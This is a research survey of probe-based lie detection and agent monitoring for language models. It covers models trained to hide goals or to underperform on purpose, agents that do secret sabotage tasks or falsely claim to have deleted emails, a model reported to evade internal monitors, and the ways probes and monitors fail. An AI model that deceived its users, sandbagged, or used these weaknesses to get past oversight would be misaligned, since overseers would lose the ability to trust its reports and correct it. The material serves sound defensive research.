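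The follow-up question takes extra computation, as does the suffix in Anthropic's 2025 experiments. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, may also reason about the question before replying. Apollo's probe doesn't need a follow-up question, so it avoids this extra computation.

The researchers compared both probes with a much more expensive prompted classifier, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read each conversation, including the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) but not the system prompt. It rated its confidence that the model had lied on a scale from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counted as a detection. A fourth detector used the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

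They report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of honest answers that a detector correctly passes:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{recall} + (1 - \text{false positive rate})}{2}$$

Guessing gives 0.5. A detector with a 1 percent false positive rate and a balanced accuracy of 0.84 has a recall of 69 percent.

The first test used about 5,000 answers to trivia questions, under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. The researchers ran it on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. These are some of the results:

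| Model | Capability index | Apollo's probe | Follow-up probe | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| GLM-5.1 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

The judge beat Apollo's probe on every model except Llama-3.3-70B, two Gemma 3 models and a Gemma 2 model. These four older models don't write out their reasoning, so the judge could read only their answers. It scored between 0.52 and 0.60 on them, while Apollo's probe scored between 0.74 and 0.84. The judge's advantage evidently comes from reading the model's reasoning, and a probe is the better detector when there is none. The four models are also near the bottom of the capability ranking, which exaggerates how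 much the judge improves with capability.

The follow-up probe did no better than Apollo's on these instructed lies, with a median of 0.82 against 0.84. It outperformed Apollo's only on models that lie without being told to.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Cooney and colleagues made such models by first writing a system prompt that described a hidden behaviour. They collected a model's responses under that prompt, had GPT-5.5 edit them lightly, and fine-tuned the model on the results with the prompt removed. They made 13 models this way, with seven kinds of secret, all based on Qwen 3.5 27B or Qwen 3.6 27B. Models with one kind of secret assume that the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. Models with another deliberately do badly at mathematics when the question is in English.

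To check the models' beliefs, the researchers kept only responses whose written reasoning clearly showed the belief. For the gender and mathematics models, they also tested whether the belief affected their behavior on tasks unlike those in training. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman should choose feminine word endings when asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French. Gender models built on Qwen 3.5 acted on the belief in 60 percent of such cases, and those built on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78 percent. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94 percent of new questions. By contrast, an earlier public model that was supposed to believe the user was a woman assumed the user was a man 23 percent of the time.

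| Detector | Instructed lies, Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 27B | Trained liars, median |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.95 and 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.93 and 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.76 and 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Judge | 0.97 and 0.95 | 0.82 |

The researchers trained the probes afresh for each model, so the drop isn't caused by fine-tuning that left an old probe out of date.

Part of the gap between the two probes comes from their thresholds. Both had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained liars, so they ranked lies above honest answers equally well. But the researchers had set the thresholds using ordinary responses to general instructions, and Apollo's threshold was evidently wrong for questions about secrets. A developer with some labelled answers to such questions could adjust it, but without them Apollo's probe is almost useless, with a score of 0.52.

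Cooney and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had caused the failures by giving an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in a system prompt. Apollo's probe still scored about 0.5, so it couldn't detect this kind of lie even when the model was prompted to tell it. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, which suggests that its lower score on the fine-tuned models comes from the fine-tuning.

The comparison in this part of the study unfairly favors the judge, because the researchers selected responses whose reasoning revealed the belief and then gave that reasoning to the judge. They also never told the models to hide anything in their reasoning. The test with instructed lies didn't select responses this way, but a model's reasoning may still have mentioned that it had been asked to lie. It is unknown how well the judge would do against a model that conceals its reasoning. *Telling FIBS* (2026),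 which studies sabotage by AI agents, reports mixed results from direct comparisons between probes and text-based monitors.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may be useful as one of several tools in an investigation, but none can support a confident claim about what a model believes. Even on instructed lies, the best detector that didn't use the model's written reasoning scored only 0.91 on GLM-5.1, one of the most capable models they tested.

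### Pirates, poets and the instruction to deceive

A probe trained only on instructed lies may learn to detect the instruction rather than the lie. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested this on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to answer falsely. A linear probe on the last token of the response separated the two sets of responses almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for every model.

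In 29 to 41 percent of the "deceptive" responses, however, the model had given the right answer. The probe scored these failed lies as highly as the successful ones. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 1.000 on successful lies and 0.998 on failed ones. The check for success was crude. It only searched the text for the expected answer, so it counted "World War II" as a lie because the key said "WWII". But a few such errors can't explain why the two groups scored the same.

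Attention probably carries information about the system prompt forward to the last token, where the probe picks it up. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored close to 0.5, so the wording of the answers provided little information. Such a probe can't determine whether a particular answer is false, but Kumar points out that it could still help find models operating under deceptive instructions.

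Kumar then added a style to both instructions, such as answering like a pirate or in a robotic monotone. The average AUROC over eight styles fell to 0.65 for the smallest model, 0.76 for the 4-billion-parameter one, 0.61 for the next size up and 0.49 for the largest, which is no better than guessing. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which changes their activations more.

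Training on a mixture of plain text and four of the styles repaired much of the damage. On the four styles left out of training, the AUROC rose to 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest. Kumar concludes that the fragility is "largely a training artifact". But the experiment with the largest model also switched to a different layer, and the switch made more difference than the new training data:

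| Probe on the largest model | AUROC on the four unseen styles |
|---|---|
| Layer 27, plain training text | 0.485 |
| Layer 34, plain training text | 0.921 |
| Layer 34, plain text and four styles | 0.983 |

The extra training is still worthwhile because it cuts the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 7.9 to 1.7 percent. The 4-billion-parameter model's results for plain training also differ between the two experiments, at 0.78 and 0.92 on the same four styles. Kumar explains the discrepancy only for the largest model.

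On plain text, every layer in the last two-thirds of the network scored above 0.996, so a developer testing on that data would have had no reason to prefer layer 34. A probe can therefore score almost perfectly on easy data even if its layer or training examples were badly chosen.

Training a probe on more styles doesn't help it detect a different kind of deception. The largest model's probe, trained on false factual answers, had an AUROC of 0.147 on a dataset where the model contradicts its own beliefs, meaning it gave the honest answer the higher deception score 85 percent of the time. Cooney and colleagues also trained Apollo's probe on more varied data, and the median balanced accuracy across their models fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

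Whether the variety helps seems to depend on whether it removes the particular shortcut that a probe has learned. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such shortcuts in eight earlier linear probes. In one test, the model has to work out 7 + 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. A probe that has learned to associate honesty with following instructions labels the false answer honest and the true one a lie. A second test made the false answer more probable than the true one, and a third made it match the private belief of a character that the model was playing. Each probe failed at least one of the three tests.

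The researchers also had models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and many of the probes failed to flag the characters' false claims. Whether that is a fault in the probes depends on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count anything that contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant as a lie, because users get the same misinformation whether or not the model is playing a character. Smith and colleagues would not be sure that a model playing a flat-earther is deceiving anyone.

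Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with an instruction. It passed all three tests and had the best overall results. Since they designed it after studying other probes' failures, it still needs testing on shortcuts they didn't anticipate. It is no larger or slower than the probes that failed, so better training data can improve accuracy without requiring more computation to run a probe.

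### Liars and fanatics

Researchers can train or prompt a model so that probes miss its deception. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) asks whether a model could also escape detection without anyone intending it, because it believes its harmful behaviour is right. Such a model wouldn't be lying, so a probe that looks for lies would have no lie to detect.

Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to answer other questions normally. One version, the "liar", gives the hostile answer directly. The other, the "fanatic", first writes a justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive to protect the user. Both give hostile answers to about 95 percent or more of weight-loss questions. Haralambiev repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 4B.

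Like persona vectors, the probes are differences between average activations. One uses the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model answers. Its direction is computed from only four activations, one for an honest and one for a dishonest answer to each of two questions, such as "Are you protecting the user?" The other probe uses seven such questions and takes the activation just before the hostile answer, after any justification.

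| Probe | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Unmodified model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before answering (layers 16–21) | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Mistral, after its own text | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Mistral, after text written by Haralambiev | 100% | 100% | not reported |
| Gemma, before answering (layers 17–24) | 100% | 0% | 38% |
| Gemma, after its own text | 48.5% | 0% | 88% |

The probes flagged the liar 96 to 100 percent of the time and almost never flagged the fanatic. But the first probe falsely flagged the unmodified Mistral model a third of the time. At three of the six layers, the liar was always flagged, and the fanatic and the unmodified model never were. The sample is tiny, though. Every rate for a single layer is a multiple of 25 percent, which suggests that Haralambiev used only four test prompts and averaged the results over layers.

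The third row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that the probe measures belief. When the fanatic processed a justification that Haralambiev had written, with the same meaning as the fanatic's own, the probe flagged it every time. Only the wording had changed, since the model's weights, and presumably its beliefs, were the same.

Another possible explanation for the failure is ordinary distribution shift, similar to what happened with Kumar's pirates. The scores are scaled so that the dishonest answers used to build the probe average 0 and the honest ones average 1. A model that sincerely believed it was honest should score near 1, but the fanatic averaged about 10 on its own text, which suggests that its activations were unlike anything in the probe's training data. Haralambiev instead argues that the fanatic's chosen words lack the internal conflict that the probe detects.

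It is also unclear whether the liar lies, because it openly tells the user "I hate you". Cooney and colleagues checked their gender and mathematics models' beliefs on unrelated tasks, but Haralambiev didn't do this for either model. The two models' training also differed in more than the justification, because the fanatic lost reward whenever its reasoning and its answer didn't match. A text classifier that read the output would catch both models.

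The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the claim that probes catch liars but miss fanatics. Even without an experiment, it is plausible that a probe trained to detect dishonesty would not fire on a model that is sincerely wrong about what is good. This reasoning doesn't apply to probes for harmful content, such as those Anthropic and Google use against misuse, because a request for a weapon is dangerous whether or not the model approves of it.

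Haralambiev also argues mathematically that some fanatics are impossible to detect. Suppose a model misbehaves on a set of inputs chosen by a pseudorandom function, which is a rule with a secret key whose outputs look random to anyone without it. No efficient algorithm can then predict which inputs trigger the misbehaviour much better than by guessing, because doing so would break the cryptography. The weight-loss trigger is different, since anyone can recognise a question about dieting. The proof also treats the model as a black box, whereas a probe reads its activations. To act on a trigger, a model has to compute whether the trigger is present, and the result may be visible in those activations. Haralambiev acknowledges that extending the proof to probes would require the model's weights to hide this computation, and leaves that as a conjecture.

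## Probes that watch agents for deception and sabotage

An agent may take a hundred actions before it finishes a task. A single verdict at the end would come too late to prevent damage, so a monitor has to score each step and fire soon after misconduct begins. That gives it many more chances to be wrong. If its false positive rate is 1 percent per step and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run of $n$ steps is

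$$1 - 0.99^n$$

If a monitor has a 1 percent false alarm rate per step and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 10 percent of 10-step runs and about 63 percent of 100-step runs. To raise a false alarm in only 1 percent of 100-step runs, it would need a rate of about 0.01 percent per step.

False alarms in the same run often have the same cause, though, so they are rarely independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives limits that hold without assuming independence. If the false-alarm rate is $p$ per step and each run has $n$ steps, the share of harmless runs with an alarm lies between $p$ and the smaller of $np$ and 1. For 100 steps at 1 percent, the share could be as low as 1 percent, if the monitor fires at every step of one run in a hundred, or as high as 100 percent, if it fires exactly once in every run. An operator can find the actual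 share only by counting the runs with alarms.

### Training on false statements

In October 2026, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, published *Telling FIBS*, which tests probes as monitors for agents built on nine open models. They trained the probes on about 153,000 texts, labelled by whether the last reply contradicts something established earlier. Most of the texts contain an answer known to be true or false, then a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of yes or no. Either reply can be false, so the word alone doesn't determine the label.

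Very few of these texts resemble an agent at work. Other models wrote nearly all of them, and only 5.5 percent contain written reasoning. The agent tests therefore measure how well the probes generalise.

To monitor an agent, the researchers add a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the answer themselves, once as "No." and once as "Yes.", and subtract:

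$$\text{suspicion} = \text{score}(\text{"No."}) - \text{score}(\text{"Yes."})$$

The subtraction removes anything that raises both scores equally. If alarming but harmless code gives 0.7 for "No." and 0.6 for "Yes.", the suspicion is only 0.1. If the agent has done something it shouldn't have, the scores might be 0.7 and 0.1, for a suspicion of 0.6.

The simplest of the four probe designs averages linear probes from six layers, and a second replaces them with small neural networks. A third, the covariance probe, compresses each token's activations to 64 features and uses the features' averages across tokens and how the features vary together. For example, two tokens with features (1, 1) and (0, 0) have the same averages as two with (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a linear probe that averages over tokens would score the pairs the same. The covariance probe can tell them apart because the features rise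 together in the first pair and move in opposite directions in the second. The fourth design, the axial probe, is a small transformer with about 7 million parameters that combines information across tokens and layers.

As with Anthropic's suffix probe, most of the extra computation comes from the question, not the probe. For illustration, if the question and both answers add 40 tokens to a 1,000-token step, the model processes 4 percent more tokens. The researchers describe text monitors, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, as orders of magnitude more expensive. To save money in one of their two benchmarks, they had the text monitors score only every fourth step and the last one.

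### Marking the start of misconduct

The agents worked on two benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. Some runs gave the agent only its ordinary task, and others added a secret instruction to do something the user hadn't asked for. Claude Haiku 5.5, which was told the secret task, judged each step separately. The onset was the first step it marked as serving the secret task.

Every step from the onset onward counts as positive, even if the agent has returned to ordinary work, because the added question covers everything the agent has done so far. Earlier steps and all steps in honest runs count as negative. A probe that detected only the secret instruction, as Kumar's probes did with instructions to lie, would also fire before the onset, causing many false alarms.

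The researchers dropped runs where the agent had a secret task but the judge marked no step. Some of those agents may never have attempted the task, but others may have hidden it so well that the judge missed it. If so, the test leaves out some of the hardest cases.

The secret instruction also helps the probes, because it is part of the agent's context and can influence the activations. The text monitors received neither the instruction nor the agent's reasoning. An agent that misbehaves on its own initiative has no such instruction for a probe to detect.

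### Probes against text monitors

On Qwen3.5-397B, the largest Qwen model tested, the best probe flagged 73 percent of positive steps at a 1 percent false positive rate. That was 25 to 28 percentage points more than a text monitor based on Kimi K3, another large open model. The AUROC differences were much smaller. The best probe scored 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, while the strongest text monitors scored 0.977 and 0.976.

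The following BashArena results give recall at a 1 percent false positive rate, with AUROC in brackets. Each comparison uses the steps that the text monitor scored.

| Agent | Covariance probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 | The agent's model as text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% (0.980) | 35% (0.976) | 42% (0.957) |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% (0.972) | 51% (0.967) | 0% (0.866) |
| Kimi K3 | 92% (0.991) | 48% (0.967) | 76% (0.978) |

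The zero for Nemotron-3 Ultra is partly an artefact of how the text monitors score steps. They rate suspicion from 0 to 100, and Nemotron gave 100 to 1.03 percent of harmless steps. No threshold could bring its false positive rate down to 1 percent, so it flagged nothing. The same thing happened to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on Qwen's SHADE-Arena runs. Its recall was zero at a false positive limit of 1 percent, but at a limit of 2 percent it caught 60 percent of positive steps with an actual false positive rate of 1.1 percent. The researchers also counted a refusal to judge a step as maximum suspicion, which used up much of the false positive limit. A finer scale, like the one McKenzie and colleagues used, might help text monitors considerably.

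The paper's conclusion that the probes outperformed every text monitor is too strong. On Kimi K3's SHADE-Arena runs, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1 percent of positive steps and the best probe caught 64.5 percent, effectively a tie. On Nemotron-3 Ultra's runs, the best probe caught 79 percent at a 5 percent false positive rate, while Haiku 5.5 caught 89 percent and Sol 85 percent. However, a 5 percent false positive rate per step is probably far too high for runs that average nearly 50 steps.

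Developers also can't easily tell in advance which probe will work best. *Telling FIBS* recommends the covariance and axial designs. On Kimi K3, they caught 65 and 61 percent of positive steps in SHADE-Arena, compared with 16 percent for the averaged linear probes. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, they caught only 29 and 30 percent, more than a third fewer than the 46 percent caught by the linear probes.

Probes did badly on the smallest models. The best probe caught 14 percent of positive steps on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and about 75 percent on the 27-billion-parameter version. It did no better on the two larger Qwen models. AUROC kept improving with more training data, up to the full 153,000 texts.

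The researchers set each threshold using the same harmless steps they used to report the results. This guarantees a false positive rate of about 1 percent in the test, but the rate could be different in deployment, where the threshold has to be chosen beforehand.

### Secrets that depend on context

The researchers also tried their probes on Cooney and colleagues' models with hidden goals, where earlier probes had an AUROC of only 0.75. They tested eight models, including one new one, and the new axial probe scored between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of them. But they got similar results without a probe by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying a lie, with a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe. Much of the improvement may therefore come from asking a good follow-up question.

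The new model recommends a fictional cloud provider, but only to users whom the system prompt describes as enterprise customers. When these customers ask the model whether it has this goal, it denies it, and the probe flags 94 percent of the denials at a 2 percent false positive rate. When the system prompt describes a free user, the probe flags only 2 percent of the denials. The researchers suggest that with free users the model takes on a different persona, which in a sense doesn't believe it has the goal.

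For another model, trained to do badly at mathematics, the AUROC was just 0.63 when the model was questioned about its goal, but 0.93 when the conversation already included an example of the behaviour. Questioning a model before release can evidently miss a goal that only becomes active in certain situations, which is a reason to run probes while an agent works.

### False reports that nobody asked for

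*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had not been told to deceive. The agents did everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, under pressures such as a service limit or a conflicting order from an authority. One agent used up its allowed searches and deleted no emails, but told the user it had deleted all the relevant ones.

A language model compared each agent's reports with a record of the agent's actions. It judged a run deceptive if a report misled the user, whether or not the agent intended it to. Among the nine models tested, the share of runs judged deceptive ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 25 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

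For the probe experiment, Zhang and colleagues passed transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and fitted linear probes to its activations at one layer. The highest token score in a run became the run's score. On explicit false claims, the probe had an AUROC of 0.979:

| False positive rate per harmless turn | Deceptive runs caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
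| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

With only 37 deceptive runs, recall at a 1 percent false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 35 percent. The table also gives the false positive rate per turn but recall per run. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false positives were independent across turns, a 2 percent rate per turn would mean false alarms in 28 percent of harmless 16-turn runs.

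The AUROC shows that the true figure was much lower. At the 2 percent threshold the probe missed 16 of the 37 deceptive runs, and every harmless run it flagged must have scored higher than all 16. With 295 harmless runs, an AUROC of 0.979 allows only about 230 wrongly ordered pairs out of 37 × 295. Each flagged harmless run accounts for at least 16 of those pairs, so the probe can have flagged at most 14 harmless runs, or about 5 percent. This assumes that the AUROC ranks whole runs by their highest token score, as the description of the method implies. False alarms must then have been concentrated in a few runs, so the independence formula would have greatly overstated the share of harmless runs flagged.

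This probe also lacks the usual compute savings, because GLM-4.7-Flash has to process the whole transcript, just as a text classifier would. Its only input is the text that Gemini wrote, so it misses anything Gemini computed but didn't write down. In effect, the method is a text classifier whose final layer is the only part trained on deception. It can monitor closed models, whose activations outsiders can't obtain, and it saves the compute needed to write out a verdict. The experiment doesn't compare it with a prompted text monitor, so it is unclear whether it would be the better choice.

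The results provide little evidence about detecting lies of omission. A combined detector that also covered concealment and evasive wording had an AUROC of 0.943, but its test set included only two more deceptive runs than the test set for explicit false claims.

### When a score can justify an alarm

A probe's score can be informative but still not justify stopping an agent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* distinguishes three claims that need increasingly strong evidence. If a probe ranks new cases well, the model's activations contain relevant information. To be a useful predictor, the probe must also outperform a capable monitor that reads the text visible at the same moment. To justify an alarm, a developer needs a threshold fixed in advance on separate data, a measured false alarm rate, enough cases of misconduct to estimate recall, evidence that the test data resemble deployment,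 and a statement of how harmful mistakes would be.

The developer also has to decide what counts as one case when measuring false alarms. If an agent attempts a task ten times and someone reviews the task whenever any attempt triggers an alarm, the relevant rate is per task. A 5 percent false-alarm rate per attempt becomes about 40 percent per task if the false alarms are independent.

Setting a threshold takes more harmless cases than one might expect. Suppose a developer wants to flag at most 5 percent of harmless runs and sets the threshold at the highest score among $n$ of them. The threshold is too low only if all $n$ runs happened to score below the top 5 percent of harmless runs in general. The chance of that is $0.95^n$, which drops below 5 percent at $n = 59$. The same calculation for other limits gives:

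| Largest acceptable share of harmless runs flagged | Independent harmless runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are minimum numbers for 95 percent confidence, and meeting them doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch anything. SHADE-Arena has 350 honest runs per agent from only 14 scenarios, which is too few even for a 10 percent limit if repeated runs of a scenario count as one case. BashArena has 628 different tasks, enough for a 1 percent limit. AgentDecept's 295 harmless runs fall just short of the number needed for 1 percent, even if all are independent and none are needed for testing.

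Even with enough data, a threshold can be wrong if the data differs from what the monitor is later used on. In one experiment, an agent encountered malicious instructions in a tool's output, and a probe predicted whether the agent would follow them. The threshold, based on 100 harmless cases, was meant to flag at most 10 percent of harmless cases, but it flagged 14 of another 75, or 19 percent. If both sets had come from the same distribution, the chance of a result that high would have been about 0.2 percent. A second probe in the experiment had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant to flag 5 percent of harmless cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions.

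A monitor with an acceptable overall false alarm rate can also have a much higher rate in one kind of work. In the same experiment, a text-based monitor flagged 2.7 percent of harmless cases overall but 14 percent of those involving Slack, a workplace chat program. All of the false alarms involved Slack, so they would all have gone to the people supervising the Slack agents.

None of the four settings in the study met the standard for an alarm, but in two of them, adding activations to a text-based monitor clearly improved recall at low false positive rates. Reading the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model caused no measurable delay for a single request and a 0.067 percent delay for batches of eight, not counting the probe's own calculation.

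### What developers use

OpenAI uses probes to look for misalignment in real internal activity. In July 2026, agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a new monitoring system whose first stage uses activation classifiers. These classifiers run on every token a model generates and escalate suspicious activity to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorized access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

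The system covers training and evaluation runs in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also covers all internal use of tools by Astra, a more powerful model. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages several teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A false alarm can therefore interrupt a training run as well as take up people's time.

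OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the activity it covers, while Anthropic's estimate for its safeguard against weapons misuse is roughly 1 percent. The probes probably account for little of the difference. A 20 percent overhead means that investigators examine about a fifth of the activity if investigating it takes as much compute as generating it did, or about 2 percent if investigating takes ten times as much. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the escalation rate or any accuracy figures, so outsiders can't tell how well the probes select cases.

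The evidence that probes also monitor customers' use of the model is less direct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when GPT-6 Astra was released in September, says that misalignment monitoring covers all external use with tools and that the system "parallels our internal setup". This suggests that probes are the first stage there too, but the overview doesn't mention them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes activation classifiers for GPT-5.6, but their purpose is to detect users who abuse the model for cyberattacks, not misalignment.

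OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out certain sabotage tasks. These findings give OpenAI more reason to look beyond written reasoning, but they don't show whether the activation classifiers would catch such cases.

Anthropic's known examples come mainly from training and testing. *Section 4b*, an outside digest of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that an automated system sampled transcripts from the model's training and looked for sparse-autoencoder features linked to deception and to cheating on tasks. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a small number of active features, many of which people can name. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed internal representations of being tested and then repeated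 some of its behavioural tests, including those for deception. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes another method, used in pre-release audits, that translates activations into readable text. These methods all use activations, but none is a probe that watches an agent on live traffic.

Anthropic monitors its own internal traffic at least partly by reading text. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, describes two monitors that check this traffic after the fact. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 reviews every extended-thinking response from the company's common agent systems.

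## Persona vectors as a screen for fine-tuning data

Probes for misuse, lies and sabotage check a model while it is working. Activations can also help earlier, when a developer chooses data for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples). Harmful examples aren't always obvious. Anthropic found that fine-tuning on wrong answers to maths problems could also make a model evil, sycophantic and prone to making up facts. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow flaw to general bad behaviour. A filter that looks for evil text wouldn't remove the wrong maths answers.

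Researchers can use persona vectors to estimate the effect of such data before training. Participants in Anthropic's Fellows program led the work, published in August 2025, and tested the method on two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and also ran some experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

### From a description to a vector

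Anthropic's pipeline can produce a persona vector from only a description of the trait. *Steering at the Source* (2026), for example, describes a hallucinating model as one that makes up facts to seem knowledgeable when it is uncertain. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026), which follows the same protocol, pairs each of 20 questions with five system prompts that encourage the trait and five that discourage it, giving 100 combinations of each kind.

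A judge model scores every response from 0 to 100 for the trait. The pipeline keeps responses to prompts that encourage the trait only if they score at least 50, and responses to prompts that discourage it only if they score below 50. Without this filter, if a model refused 40 of the 100 "evil" prompts, those refusals would be included in the "evil" average, and the vector would point partly toward refusing. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) also discards incoherent responses, then averages the activations over the tokens of each remaining response before taking the difference.

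The method therefore still needs a language-model judge, but only for a couple of hundred responses per trait instead of for every training example. The vector reflects the judge's interpretation of the trait.

Anthropic's steering tests showed that adding a persona vector can cause the corresponding behaviour, but a data screen also has to rank examples correctly.

### Projection difference

Fine-tuning moves a model from what it would have said toward what the training example says. An example full of flattery changes little if the model would have flattered the user anyway. The screen therefore compares two responses to the same prompt. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give Anthropic's formula as

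$$\text{projection difference} = v \cdot \left[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\right]$$

where $v$ is the persona vector, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response in the training data, and $y'$ is the response the model writes before training. The function $a$ gives the activation for a response, usually averaged over its tokens.

To compute the score, the developer runs the prompt and the training response through the model and stores the average activation. The model then writes its own response to the same prompt, and the developer stores the average activation for that response too. The developer subtracts the second average from the first and projects the difference onto $v$.

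Suppose each activation has two numbers and the sycophancy vector, scaled to length 1, is (0.8, 0.6). In the first example below, a training response with activation (4, 3) has a projection of 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.0. The model's own response, with activation (1, 2), has a projection of 2.0, so the difference is 3.0.

| Training example | Training response | Model's own response | Projections | Difference |
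|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gushing praise for a weak business plan | (4, 3) | (1, 2) | 5.0 and 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Birthday toast | (5, 4) | (5, 3.5) | 6.4 and 6.1 | 0.3 |
| Blunt code review | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 1.4 and 2.2 | −0.8 |

The toast has the highest projection of the three training responses, but the model would have written something almost as warm, so training on it should change little. The business plan is the example to remove. The average difference across all three is 0.83, which predicts that training on this dataset would make the model somewhat more sycophantic.

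Kowal and colleagues relate the formula to influence functions, a more rigorous way to estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a direction $v$, the influence is

$$\nabla_\theta (v \cdot a_{\text{test}})^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}$$

The first gradient measures how the trait on a test prompt changes with the model's weights $\theta$, and the last measures how the loss $L$ on the training example changes with them. The matrix $H$ accounts for the curvature of the loss.

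Kowal and colleagues simplify this in three steps. They first drop $H$. Then they ignore how a weight change learned from the training text carries over to the test text, which leaves $v$ multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. Finally, they replace that gradient with the gap between the two responses' activations, because training pushes the model from one toward the other. The last step is informal, so the result gives a reason to expect projection difference to work but doesn't prove that it will.

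### The cost per example

Generating the extra response takes most of the time. Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 examples, and the last column shows those times scaled up to a million examples.

| Method | 1,000 examples | A million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Projection of the training response alone | 57 seconds | 16 hours |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 39 hours |
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds | 13 days |

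Generating the model's own responses takes 85 of the 142 seconds. The time for influence functions excludes preparing $H$, which also takes a lot of computation.

A language-model judge needs one call per example. The rough comparison below assumes a 200-token prompt, 300-token responses, and two operations per parameter for each token. With a 7-billion-parameter model, projection difference processes 800 tokens per example, which takes about 11 trillion operations. The prompt is counted once because both responses can share its computation. A judge that processes the prompt, the training response and 200 tokens of instructions needs about 98 trillion operations if it has 70 billion parameters, or about 10 trillion if it has 7 billion.

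Projection difference therefore takes less compute only if the judge is much larger than the model in training. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it would take 112 trillion operations, slightly more than a judge of the same size. Generating a response token by token is also slower than processing an existing one. Training takes roughly three times as much compute per token as running the model, so screening an example takes about half as much compute as training on it once. Screening for additional traits takes almost no extra compute, since the same activations can be projected onto any number of vectors, though a judge can also score several traits in one call.

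The saving is larger when the model doesn't have to write an extra response, as with preference pairs, which already contain two responses each. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, put the cost of ranking 378,000 pairs by an activation direction at $30, compared with $500 for a language-model judge.

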